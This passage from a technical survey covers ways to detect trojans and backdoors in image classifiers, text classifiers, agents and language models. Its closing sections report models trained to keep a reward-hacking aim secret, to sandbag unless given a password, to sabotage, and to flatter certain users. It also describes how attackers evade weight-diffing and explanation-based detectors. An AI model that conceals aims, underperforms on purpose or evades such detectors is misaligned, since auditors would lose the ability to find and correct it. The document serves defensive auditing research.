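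Narrowing the search to three tasks made the scan more accurate. When the researchers ran the second stage on all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and reported the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones. Comparing a model with its base model can also cause the scan to miss a trojan. Two models that put "Birds" into their poems went undetected because the base model sometimes wrote about birds too.

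An inspector also has to include the poisoned task among the candidates. When it was missing, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. More varied training data can push the poisoned task out of the top three. In a smaller test with 12 poisoned models, raising the number of ordinary training tasks from 20 to 100 cut the number of correct reports from eight to at most two. Checking ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to eight but required 3.3 times as much response generation.

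### Comparing a model's weights with its base

With the weights of both models, an inspector can look directly at what fine-tuning changed, an approach called model diffing. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on trojans in a public model with four billion parameters. Their best method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

It does this for the matrices that write into the stream of activations passing from layer to layer, then finds the directions in which each difference is strongest. A tool called the J++-lens estimates how a push in each direction would affect the model's final output and turns the result into a ranked list of tokens. If a trojan makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top.

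The researchers trained five trojans, with triggers that ranged from an odd string of characters to any mention of Elon Musk. They trained one trojan in two ways, then made a second version of each of the resulting six that hid its behaviour when the trigger was absent, which gave 12 settings. In 11 of these, the first ten tokens included a word that named the planted behaviour.

This measures how useful the lists are, but the method is not yet a detector. The researchers knew which words to look for, while an inspector would have to notice them. The poisoned rows also made up 20% to 50% of the training data. In a normal attack, legitimate changes could push the trojan much further down the list.

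An attacker can also evade the weight comparison. Shuffling and rescaling the model's hidden units left its answers unchanged but moved the highest-ranked whale word from 1st place to 101st. Training only the matrices that read from the stream moved it to 261st. Diff Mining, which compares the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text, still ranked a whale word first in both cases. But it failed on the version trained to hide its behaviour on ordinary text, where the best whale word fell to 8,582nd. The weight comparison still ranked a whale word first on that version. An inspector should therefore compare both weights and outputs, though an attacker might combine these tricks.

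Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For most of the trojans, the suspicious words were absent from the top of the controls' lists. The exception was a trojan that made the model comply with harmful requests. In one of its two versions, words such as "unethical" and "illegal" ranked just as high for the control, which had only learned to refuse. The comparison correctly showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not whether a trigger would switch them off.

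## Using explanation methods to find triggers

Explanation methods such as saliency maps may show an inspector the trigger itself, which weight analysis does not. If a trigger determines a model's output, an explanation of that output should point to the trigger.

In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) tried this on chest X-rays. They used a public collection of 112,120 images to train networks that recognise 14 diseases. They put a black three-by-three-pixel square on 40% of the training images and labelled them with one chosen disease. At the best point in training, the trojaned networks gave that disease a probability of at least 90% on 99.8% of triggered X-rays from people without it. For networks trained on clean data, the figure was 26.8%. Both kinds of network diagnosed clean X-rays equally well, with a ROC-AUC of about 0.85.

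On a clean X-ray, the saliency map was brightest over the middle of the lungs. When the researchers added the square, the bright area moved to the breastbone, where the square was. A radiologist who knew that the disease doesn't show there would have reason to question the diagnosis. But the researchers illustrate this with only one X-ray and didn't test a trigger placed where a doctor would expect to see the disease.

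### How Grad-CAM works

Nwadike and colleagues made their maps with a method that many later studies also use, introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). Many layers of an image network arrange their activations in grids called feature maps. Each feature map responds to one learned pattern, such as a patch of yellow, and each of its cells measures how strongly that pattern appears in one part of the picture.

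For a class c, Grad-CAM first gives each feature map Aᵏ a weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here yᶜ is the network's score for the class and Z is the number of cells. The weight is the average amount by which the score would rise if the activations in that map rose slightly. The saliency map is then

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains.

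Suppose a trojaned network has two feature maps of four cells each. One responds to red octagons and the other to yellow. The network classifies a stop sign with a yellow square at the bottom right as "speed limit". The gradients of the speed-limit score with respect to the four cells of the yellow map are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, and their average, 1, is the map's weight. For the octagon map, the gradients are −0.4, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.5, so the weight is −0.5.

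| Cell | Octagon map | Yellow map | Weighted sum | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Only the cell with the yellow square lights up. Grad-CAM then enlarges the small grid to the size of the picture, which makes its maps blurry. Nwadike and colleagues got a sharper result from a middle layer of the network than from the last one, probably because a few black pixels are a simple pattern that earlier layers detect better.

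Without the yellow square, the yellow map is zero everywhere, so all four weighted sums are negative and the map for "speed limit" is blank. The map for "stop" shows an octagon, as it would in a clean network, so neither map shows any sign of the trigger. One solution is to check every input as it arrives, since the trojan can't do any harm until a triggered input appears. Another is to look for traces of the trojan in the network's response to clean inputs.

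### SentiNet pastes the suspicious region onto other pictures

A bright region on a saliency map isn't suspicious in itself, because every correct prediction has one too. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, distinguish the two cases by checking whether the region has the same effect elsewhere. A trigger that works on any picture should change the answer wherever someone pastes it. Their program checks an incoming image in five steps:

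1. Classify the image, then classify separate segments of it to find other classes that might be present.
2. Use Grad-CAM to mark the region behind the network's answer, and subtract the regions that support the other classes.
3. Paste the remaining region onto 100 clean images and count how many of them now get the same answer as the suspect image.
4. Repeat this with the region's contents replaced by random noise, and record the network's average confidence.
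5. Compare both numbers with those for ordinary clean images, and flag the suspect image if it is an outlier.

Step 4 controls for pieces that change the network's answer simply by covering the object underneath. A large piece of any picture can do this, but noise of the same shape would then disturb the network too. A trigger changes many answers even though the noise has little effect.

The researchers tested SentiNet on a face-recognition network with a trojan that made the network identify anyone as one particular actor. SentiNet detected 365 of the 368 images on which the trigger worked and wrongly flagged one of 400 clean images. It did less well on a network from the *BadNets* researchers, in which a yellow flower caused stop signs to be classified as warning signs. There it detected 114 of 134 images, or 85%, and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean ones. Chou and colleagues attribute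 the difference to the second network's coarser map, a grid of 12 by 12 cells rather than the 16 by 16 used for faces, which made the marked region more likely to include parts of the sign unrelated to the trigger.

SentiNet also detects adversarial patches, which fool networks that nobody has tampered with. In a video of a banana next to a printed patch, it flagged 93.7% of the frames with the patch and 9.8% of those without. Detecting these patches is useful for protecting a system in operation, but it means that an alarm doesn't prove the network contains a trojan.

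The pasting test assumes that the trigger is small and works on every class. A colour filter covers the whole picture, so there is no region to cut out. A trigger that affects only stop signs, like the conditional triggers in TrojAI's fourth round, would have no effect on most of the 100 clean images. Chou and colleagues estimate that each check takes about 2.5 seconds, which is too slow for a moving car.

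### NeuronInspect compares the maps for different classes

In the example above, the saliency map for the clean stop sign was blank because Grad-CAM multiplied the yellow map's weight by an activation of zero. The network may still be sensitive to yellow. *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) tries to detect this sensitivity using only clean images.

For each clean image and each class, NeuronInspect calculates how much the class's score would rise if each pixel changed slightly. It discards negative gradients, because it is looking for places where a change would favour the class. A classifier with 43 kinds of traffic sign therefore produces 43 maps for every image. The program then calculates three numbers for each class:

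- **Sparseness** is the total brightness of the map, Σ|Mᵢⱼ|. A map that highlights only a small trigger area has a low total.
- **Smoothness** is Σ|∇²Mᵢⱼ|, which measures how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. A compact patch scores lower than scattered dots.
- **Persistence** measures how much the map changes from one image to the next. The program turns each map into black and white and combines the maps with the exclusive-or operation. For two images, this counts the pixels that are white in one map but not in the other.

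A four-pixel example shows how the last measure works. If the maps for "speed limit" are 0001 for both a stop sign and a yield sign, they score 0, while maps of 1100 and 0110 for "no entry" score 2 because they differ in two places. The target class should have unusually low numbers, because the same spot matters whatever the picture shows. NeuronInspect adds the three numbers with fixed weights, applies an outlier test like Neural Cleanse's, and flags any class with an index above 2.

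Huang and colleagues tested NeuronInspect on German traffic signs with 1% of the training data poisoned. They used two trigger patterns, two positions and five sizes, from 6 to 14 pixels wide. NeuronInspect identified the right target class, and no other, in all 20 combinations. Neural Cleanse did so in 11 and missed every 14-pixel trigger. NeuronInspect took 54 seconds per network, compared with 557 for Neural Cleanse. NeuronInspect also detected a faint pattern that covered the whole image, but barely, with an index of 2.24.

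Most of this success comes from persistence. In one test, sparseness alone gave an index of 1.73 and smoothness alone gave 1.36, both too low to flag anything. Persistence alone gave 2.9, but also flagged two clean classes. A trigger that appears in a different place each time would probably leave a less persistent trace, but the researchers didn't test one. They also list only one clean network for each dataset, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The clean network for handwritten digits had an index of 1.77, not far below the cut-off.

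### Sensitivity in trained agents

SRI International's team in the TrojAI programme used a similar idea for agents in LavaWorld, the grid in which a trojaned agent walks into lava. For an ordinary situation without a trigger, the detector calculates the Jacobian, a table of derivatives

Jᵢⱼ = ∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ

where xⱼ is one of the numbers the agent receives about its surroundings and zᵢ is its score for an action, such as moving forward. It does the same for the agent's estimate of its future reward. In a clean agent, lava ahead should push the score for moving forward down, so some of the derivatives are strongly negative. In one of the team's examples, the trojaned agent had no such negative values to keep it out of the lava. The poisoned rewards seem to have weakened its avoidance of lava in general.

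The team collected these derivatives from many clean situations and gave them to a classifier trained on agents known to be clean or trojaned, so no person has to look at them. The ROC-AUC was 0.99 in LavaWorld and 0.98 in the randomised version, for which the team made no adjustments. The programme's results summary lists 1.00 for the team in both rounds. This is good evidence that the signature carries over to a new environment, but the two environments have the same task and the same danger. An inspector with a single agent of an unfamiliar kind would have nothing to train the classifier on.

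### Attention and gradients in text

In text, an explanation can highlight single words. SRI's team studied BERT, an older language model that many people adapt to classify text. They found that the trigger in a poisoned input draws the attention of the other tokens regardless of context, which they call attention drift.

Strong attention to the trigger isn't a universal sign of a trojan. Bullwinkel and colleagues found almost the reverse in text-generating models, where attention from the question's tokens to the trigger was very low. An inspector should therefore check which pattern is known for the type of model being inspected.

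Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, combine attention with gradients to check texts as they arrive. For each token t, they add up the attention aₜ that it receives from all tokens, averaged over the whole model. They also measure the gradient gₜ, which shows how strongly the predicted class's score depends on that token. With ā and ḡ as the averages over the text, the token's score is

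s(t) = (aₜ − ā) × gₜ/ḡ

and the anomaly score of the text is the highest score of any token. Take the four-word review "cf dull slow film", in which "cf" is the trigger. Suppose the words receive attention of 2.2, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which averages 1, and have gradients of 6, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 2. The score for "cf" is 1.2 × 3 = 3.6, while the other words all score slightly below zero.

If a text's anomaly score is higher than those of 95% of clean texts, the program changes one or two letters of the suspicious word and classifies the text again. A reader can usually still understand the altered text, but the trigger no longer matches what the model learned.

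Das and colleagues tested this on all 27 combinations of three small language models, three attacks and three datasets. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to zero in all nine combinations that used BERT. It was 9% or less in all the others except the word-substitution attack on ALBERT with film reviews. In that case the ASR was still 20.1%, and clean accuracy was only 81.5%, compared with about 92% under several other defences. The threshold also had to be much lower for ALBERT, which flags about a third of clean texts. The method assumes that the attacker uses short, rare words, and the tests used strings such as "cf" and "mb".

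### Measuring a word's influence across the training set

An ordinary word such as "fever" can also be a trigger, and it may not stand out in any single text. *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) therefore averages each word's influence over the training set. This requires access to the training data, so the method suits an owner about to train a classifier rather than a buyer with a finished one.

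The program first trains a small temporary classifier on part of the data. It then removes one word at a time from the examples labelled with the target class and measures how much the score for that class falls:

S(w, x) = f(x) − f(x without w)

Finally, the program averages S(w, x) over all the examples x that contain the word w. Suppose removing "fever" from three records labelled "hypertension" lowers the score for hypertension by 4, 5 and 6. The average influence of "fever" is 5, which is surprisingly high for a word that has little to do with high blood pressure. The program deletes every example of the target class that contains one of the most influential words, and the owner trains the real model on the remaining data.

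The extra step increased training time by 19% to 32%. The table gives the ASR with and without SCOUT for some of the tests, averaged over poison rates of 5%, 8% and 10%.

| Trigger | Task | Model | ASR without SCOUT | ASR with SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words such as "cf" | News topics | MobileBERT | 100% | 2.9% |
| A fixed sentence about a 3D film | Film reviews | MobileBERT | 100% | 0% |
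| An unusual sentence structure | Film reviews | DistilBERT | 98.9% | 56.3% |
| Biblical style | Film reviews | MobileBERT | 99.5% | 66.7% |
| "fever" | Diagnosis | DistilBERT | 94.2% | 31.4% |
| "TikTalk", an invented app | Mental health | DistilBERT | 100% | 44.2% |

SCOUT works well when the trigger is a word or fixed sentence but poorly when it is a writing style, probably because removing one word leaves the style intact. The results for "fever" and "TikTalk" are an improvement, but a trojan that works a third of the time is still dangerous in a medical system. In 18 of the 24 tests with standard attacks, SCOUT had the lowest attack success rate of the five defences. Across all 24, it reduced clean accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points.

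The procedure assumes the target class is known. An owner who doesn't know it would have to repeat the analysis for every class, which takes longer and deletes more clean examples. SCOUT also flags a fixed percentage of words, so it will flag some even in clean data. A person should read the list before deleting anything, because some words, such as "excellent" in a positive review, are supposed to influence the classification. Afane and colleagues also tested SCOUT on chatbots with a trojan that made them recommend a particular clinic. With SCOUT, the ASR ranged from 0% to 52%, depending on the model.

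### Do the maps really find the trigger?

It is usually hard to check whether a saliency map is right, because nobody knows which pixels the network relied on. With a trojaned network, the researcher knows because they planted the trigger. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) used planted triggers to test seven explanation methods on 36 trojaned image networks.

In one example, a network correctly recognises a harvester in a field. Adding a yellow square to the corner of the picture makes the network classify it as a tench, a type of fish. The square is obvious to a person, but the saliency map highlights the hay, so an inspector who trusted the map would look for the fault in the wrong place.

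Four of the methods use gradients. The simplest computes the gradient for each pixel, and guided backpropagation does the same but ignores negative signals. The other two are Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by the one from guided backpropagation. The remaining three methods hide parts of the picture and check how the model's answer changes. Occlusion slides a window across the picture, and feature ablation hides fixed blocks. LIME hides many random combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the results.

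Lin and colleagues drew a box around the area each method highlighted and measured overlap and recovery. Overlap is the area shared by the box and the trigger, divided by the total area the two cover. Recovery is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly again after the original pixels are put back inside the box. The table shows average results for 18 of the networks, each of which had eight small triggers with different target classes.

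| Method | Overlap | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradients | 0.42 | 78% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.48 | 63% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.29 | 68% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 66% |
| Occlusion | 0.51 | 87% |
| Feature ablation | 0.44 | 82% |
| LIME | 0.34 | 97% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that LIME is the only one of the seven methods that can highlight a whole trigger. LIME's low overlap is consistent with this. A 40×40-pixel box around a 20×20-pixel trigger contains the entire trigger, but the overlap is only 400/1,600, or 0.25. LIME is better at including the trigger than at showing its shape. High recovery is also easier for a method that marks large areas.

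The methods did worse on larger triggers. On the VGG-16 network, LIME's recovery fell from 98% for a trigger 20 pixels wide to 60% for one 60 pixels wide, and Grad-CAM's fell from 63% to 24%. Network design also mattered. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM usually covered the whole trigger, while on VGG-16 and AlexNet it often marked only a small area inside it. The trigger pixels it missed were sometimes enough to keep the trojan working.

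Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, criticise this test because it doesn't ensure that the trigger alone changes the answer, and because measuring the overlap of two areas is insensitive to errors in individual pixels. In their own test, they rank the pixels by importance and replace the top few per cent with those from the original image. They then measure how often the trojan still works and what share of the trigger's pixels they replaced.

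They compared nine methods on small photographs, traffic signs and ImageNet. The methods that score each pixel separately generally did better than Grad-CAM and a related method. SmoothGrad, which averages the pixel gradients over several noisy copies of the picture, was among the best at locating triggers. Integrated gradients and its variants gave the most consistent results across datasets, and they were the best on traffic signs. These methods start from a reference picture x′, usually all black, change it gradually into the real picture x, and add up the gradients along the way:

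(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

A model with one input, x, shows why this can help. Its output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. If a strong trigger gives x = 2, the ordinary gradient there is zero, so the trigger seems not to matter. But from x = 0 to x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. The formula multiplies this average by the change in x and gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole output.

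Surprisingly, more visible triggers were not easier to locate, and the poison rate had little effect. Yang and colleagues suggest that a clear trigger is easy to learn, so training doesn't have to adjust the weights as finely to respond to it. A trigger that people can't see may therefore be no harder for an explanation method to find.

The settings also affected the results. Pixel gradients worked better when the researchers ignored the sign of each gradient, and Grad-CAM worked better on probabilities than on raw scores, so a poor map may be due to the settings as much as to the method. Yang and colleagues left out LIME and occlusion as unreliable and slow, so their results don't show whether newer gradient methods are better than the method that recovered the most pictures in the 2020 test. Neither test measured whether a person would recognise the trigger from the map.

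### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether the inspector has an input that contains the trigger.

| What the inspector has | Kind of trigger | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|
| A misclassified picture and the full network | Small patch | Integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, then SentiNet's pasting test |
| A misclassified picture and the full network | Faint or spread-out pattern | Integrated gradients or SmoothGrad |
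| A misclassified picture and only the network's answers | Small patch | LIME or occlusion |
| The full network and clean pictures | Patch in a fixed place | NeuronInspect |
| A text classifier and incoming texts | Short, rare word | Attention and gradient scores |
| The training texts | Word or fixed sentence | SCOUT |
| An agent and many similar agents known to be clean or trojaned | Any that weakens normal caution | Jacobians |

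None of these is a good first choice for a colour filter or a trigger with conditions, for which trigger inversion is more suitable.

Suppose an inspector has the photograph of a stop sign that a car misread as a 120 km/h limit. A careful check would go as follows:

1. Draw the map for "120 km/h", which is the answer to be explained. A map for "stop" would show the octagon.
2. Draw a second map with a method that works differently, such as LIME after integrated gradients. If the two disagree, test both regions.
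3. Cover the highlighted region with the colour of the sign around it and classify the picture again. Lin and colleagues could restore the original pixels, but the inspector has no clean version of this photograph. If the answer doesn't change, enlarge the region, since part of the trigger may remain.
4. Paste the region onto clean signs from several classes, and paste noise of the same shape as a control. If only the stop signs change, the trigger may depend on the class.

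It also helps to compare the suspect network with a clean one of the same design. If the maps for both networks highlight the same sticker, the map alone is weak evidence of a trojan. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) used Grad-CAM to compare trojaned and clean networks in this way.

Attackers can also manipulate explanations, as *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) describes. A normal-looking map is therefore not enough to clear a model. The tests in steps 3 and 4 are worth doing with any sticker or mark the inspector can see on the sign, even when the map shows nothing unusual.

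## How well people find trojans with interactive tools

A saliency map or reconstructed trigger helps only if the person looking at it draws the right conclusion. TrojAI's sealed tests didn't involve people, so they don't measure how often that happens. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, gave human participants TrojAI models and an interactive tool that makes hidden trojans visible.

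### Making a trojan visible

The tool uses adversarial examples, pictures altered to fool a classifier. Adding a trojan's trigger to a picture is one such alteration, so a search for alterations could turn up the trigger. In an ordinary network it usually doesn't, because many tiny changes that look like noise to a person also change the answer. Sun and colleagues therefore make the network insensitive to tiny changes before they search:

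1. Smooth the classifier. Add random noise to the picture, remove the noise with a separate denoising network, and classify the result. Repeat this with new noise and take the most common answer.
2. Search for a large change to the picture that makes the smoothed classifier give a wrong answer.
3. Show the altered pictures to the user, who looks for dense spots of distinctive colour. The user either picks one pixel and makes a plain patch of its colour, or cuts out the whole spot.
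4. Paste the patch onto other test pictures and run them through the original classifier. If most of them now get the same wrong answer, the classifier probably contains a trojan.

The smoothed classifier's answer for a picture x is the class c with the highest value of

P[f(D(x + δ)) = c]

where f is the suspect classifier, D the denoiser and δ the random noise. The denoiser is needed because the suspect classifier never learned to handle noisy pictures. In step 2, the program looks for a picture x* that the smoothed classifier gets badly wrong, subject to

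‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

The left side is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values. The researchers mostly set ε to 20 or 60. If colour values run from 0 to 1, repainting a 30 by 30 pixel patch from black to white changes the image by √(30 × 30 × 3), or about 52, so a limit of 60 allows a whole patch of that size.

In one demonstration, a trojaned network distinguished pandas from aeroplanes, but a trigger, a small square of random colours, caused it to classify images as aeroplanes. The altered panda images had obvious spots of colour, mostly related to the trigger's colours. Such spots were much less common with a clean network.

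Users' patches can work better than the attacker's trigger even when they look very different from it. On a network with five classes, the best patch had an attack success rate (ASR) of 89.2%, compared with 72.6% for the original trigger and 11.0% for patches cut out at random. A working patch is therefore good evidence of a trojan and its target class, but it may not show what the attacker's trigger looks like.

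Patches can also cause errors in clean models. The researchers pasted their patches onto pictures for two clean TrojAI classifiers and reported only that the classifiers still got more than half of the pictures right. A patch near the centre of a picture may cover part of the traffic sign. It therefore helps to check whether the model assigns all the misclassified pictures to the same class, as it would with a trojan.

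### A trial with 15 people

Sun and colleagues recruited 15 people who had a computer science background and knew the basics of machine learning, but were not familiar with trojans. They divided the participants into three groups of five. Each person saw ten example classifiers and was told which were trojaned, then judged whether each of 50 others was trojaned. These 50 came from round 0 of TrojAI.

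One group used the full tool, another used a version without smoothing, and the third saw only saliency maps of clean images. The first two groups were told to call a classifier trojaned if they could make a patch that worked as a trigger.

| Group | Accuracy | ASR of users' patches on trojaned models | ASR on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed images | 89% | 97% | 6% |
| Unsmoothed images | 68% | 80% | 5% |
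| Saliency maps | 52% | – | – |

Patches that a program cut at random from the smoothed images worked only 8% of the time on trojaned models, so the users' choices mattered.

The accuracy figures are less certain than they look because each group had only five people and the paper gives only group averages. An average of 68% could mean that one person scored 92% and the other four scored 62%. If everyone in the first group did better than everyone in the second, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance, since a random split of ten people has only a 1 in 252 chance of producing that result. But if the groups' scores overlapped, one or two talented participants could account for much of the gap.

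The paper also doesn't report how many of the 50 models were trojaned. If half of the models in round 0 were trojaned, as in most TrojAI rounds, a random sample of 50 would usually contain 18 to 32 trojaned models. In that case, the saliency group's 52% is about what guessing would achieve. This group had little evidence to judge from, because a saliency map of a clean image usually shows no sign of the trigger. The group that used unsmoothed images is a fairer comparison, because it had the same tool apart from the smoothing. A single accuracy figure still doesn't separate missed trojans from false alarms, which matter differently to a buyer.

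The models were also the easiest available, since they came from round 0, NIST's trial run, where the triggers were patches. The researchers tried the tool themselves on 20 trojaned models from each of four rounds, leaving out filter triggers. Their patches had an average attack success rate of 98.8% in round 0, 95.2% in round 1, 88.0% in round 2 and 82.2% in round 3. New users would probably find the later rounds harder too, and the tool doesn't work directly on colour filters or warped images.

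### The case for keeping a person involved

Sun and colleagues see the need for a person as an advantage for two reasons. The first is that a manual check before using a classifier adds relatively little to the time it takes to train and operate it. This is reasonable for a company that buys a few models a year, but less so for a public repository with thousands of them.

Their other reason is that if a program picked out the suspicious spots, an attacker could design a trigger whose traces the program would miss, just as adversarial examples fool classifiers. Adversarial examples, by definition, don't change what a person sees, so the researchers argue that a person is much harder to fool this way.

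But an attacker can also hide a trigger from people. The researchers tried a black-and-white trigger on the network that recognised pandas, which are black and white too. The pictures showed black areas with unusually straight edges, but no obvious spots of colour. The researchers raised ε to 100 and still made patches that worked up to 88.6% of the time, but they knew what they were looking for and admit that their experience may have biased their results. The user also depends on a program for the pictures, so an attacker who can keep the trigger's traces out of the smoothed images doesn't need to fool the person.

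The trial can't settle this argument because it had no group in which a program chose the patches intelligently. The final test in step 4 is already mechanical, so a program could cut out hundreds of overlapping patches, test them all and report the best one. That would be a much stronger baseline than a single random patch.

### Recognising a trigger among eight options

Knowing that a model contains a trojan is different from knowing what sets it off. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether people could identify the trigger. They put 12 trojans into one network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, choosing triggers that anyone could recognise:

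- Four were patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network answer "bullfrog".
- Four were styles that changed the whole picture, such as giving it the texture of jaguar fur.
- Four were ordinary objects. For example, the network learned to label pictures containing a fork as "cicada".

The researchers poisoned about one image in 3,000 for each patch or style, and relabelled about one in 1,500 for each object. The patches and styles worked at least 82% of the time, and the objects between 31% and 43%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points. Half of the patches and styles worked only on images of one class. For example, a green star made the model label a wallet as an orangutan.

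Saliency methods did badly even on images that contained the trigger. The researchers compared 16 methods by how closely their maps matched the true position of a trigger patch. Only occlusion consistently did better than a simple edge detector.

The main experiment used feature synthesis, in which a program creates images that push the network towards the target class, without needing a picture of the trigger. The researchers tested seven existing methods and two of their own. One of the most successful existing methods adjusts the internal activations of an image generator until its output fools the network, which tends to give more recognisable shapes than changing pixels directly. SNAFUE, one of the new methods, takes images made this way and searches 265,457 natural image patches for those that produce similar activations in the network.

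For each trojan, participants looked at ten images from one method and chose the trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 online workers tested each method, and another 100 saw the images from all nine methods together. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and the best method led people to the right answer 49% of the time. If k is the share of answers based on real recognition and the rest are random guesses, then

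k + (1 − k)/8 = 0.49

which gives k = 0.42. So people probably recognised the trigger about two times in five.

Even this estimate may be too high, because people don't always guess at random. Casper and colleagues suspect that some useless images happened to resemble the right option more than the others. One older method, TABOR, produced essentially noise, but the noise sometimes looked more like the correct texture than like the other options. Outside an experiment, an inspector would have to name the trigger without a list of options.

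The results also varied with the kind of trigger, and none of the methods helped people recognise style triggers. Showing the images from all nine methods together gave the best results overall, though the margin was not statistically significant. The researchers also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, but CLIP performed worse and less consistently than the people.

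### Four secret trojans

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest that used the same network, including four more trojans that the researchers had kept secret. One challenge was to beat the 49% on the original 12 trojans, again with online workers choosing among eight options. Yun and colleagues set a new record. They trained an image generator to produce patches that caused the network to predict the target class but didn't look like that class. They also checked which classes the trojaned network mixed up and compared these with the ones a clean network mixed up.

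The other challenge was to name the four secret triggers by any means. All four were ordinary objects.

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Nicolson | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Moore and colleagues | Right | "Basket" | Right | Right |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Right | Right | Right | "Christmas tree" |
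| Nguyen | Right | "Barrel" | "White dog" | "Boxing gloves" |

The contestants got 15 of the 20 guesses right, with no options to choose from. This is stronger evidence that a person can work out a trigger than the multiple-choice results are, especially as the secret trojans worked only 18% to 40% of the time. But the contestants were specialists. They knew that each trojan existed, which class it targeted and that its trigger was an ordinary object, and they could practise on the 12 published trojans.

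Both entries with four right answers also used a clean network. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, ranks words by how strongly they affect the network's score for a class, then looks for those that matter much more in the trojaned network than in a clean one trained on the same photographs. An inspector without a clean network would have to remove the ordinary words by hand.

The online workers did not find the style trojans in this contest either. A synthesised image can show the shape of a patch or object, but a style is harder to recognise without the picture it came from.

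### Teams searching for a hidden aim

Experiments with language models have given inspectors much broader tasks. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an aim and keep it secret. The aim was reward hacking, or getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. This aim is not strictly a trojan, since it has no single trigger, but the inspector's job is similar. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the aim.

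This is an impressive result for an open-ended search, but four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. If every team had the same chance of success, three successes in four would fit any rate from about 20% to 99%. The experiment also couldn't measure false alarms because, as Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) point out in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, the model certainly had something wrong with it, and the open question was what the problem was.

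For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained two models to sandbag, which means to do deliberately badly on a test of ability, unless the prompt contained a password. The password works like a trigger in reverse because it switches the fault off. Another team then received these two models and three benign ones, and had to work out which were which.

After 160 hours, the team had classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three benign ones, partly because harmless oddities in their answers looked suspicious. Calling every model benign would have given three right answers. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models further, the team got two right.

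Extra training on a single correct worked example restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

A later experiment went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person worked with an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and investigate in many steps. Together they identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. Tossing a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, which probably made them much easier to find than the sandbagging models.

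### AI agents as inspectors

Experiments with human teams are hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't take part again and skilled auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes giving Marks and colleagues' challenge to an AI agent instead. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its activations. It found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it settled on an early theory. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used the challenge while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

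The AuditBench experiments cover more kinds of behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained them not to confess to it. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its final ten guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text, outside the chat format.

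One of the behaviours is close to a trojan. The model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else, so the user's employer is the trigger. The agent rarely found this in ordinary conversation. A different tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

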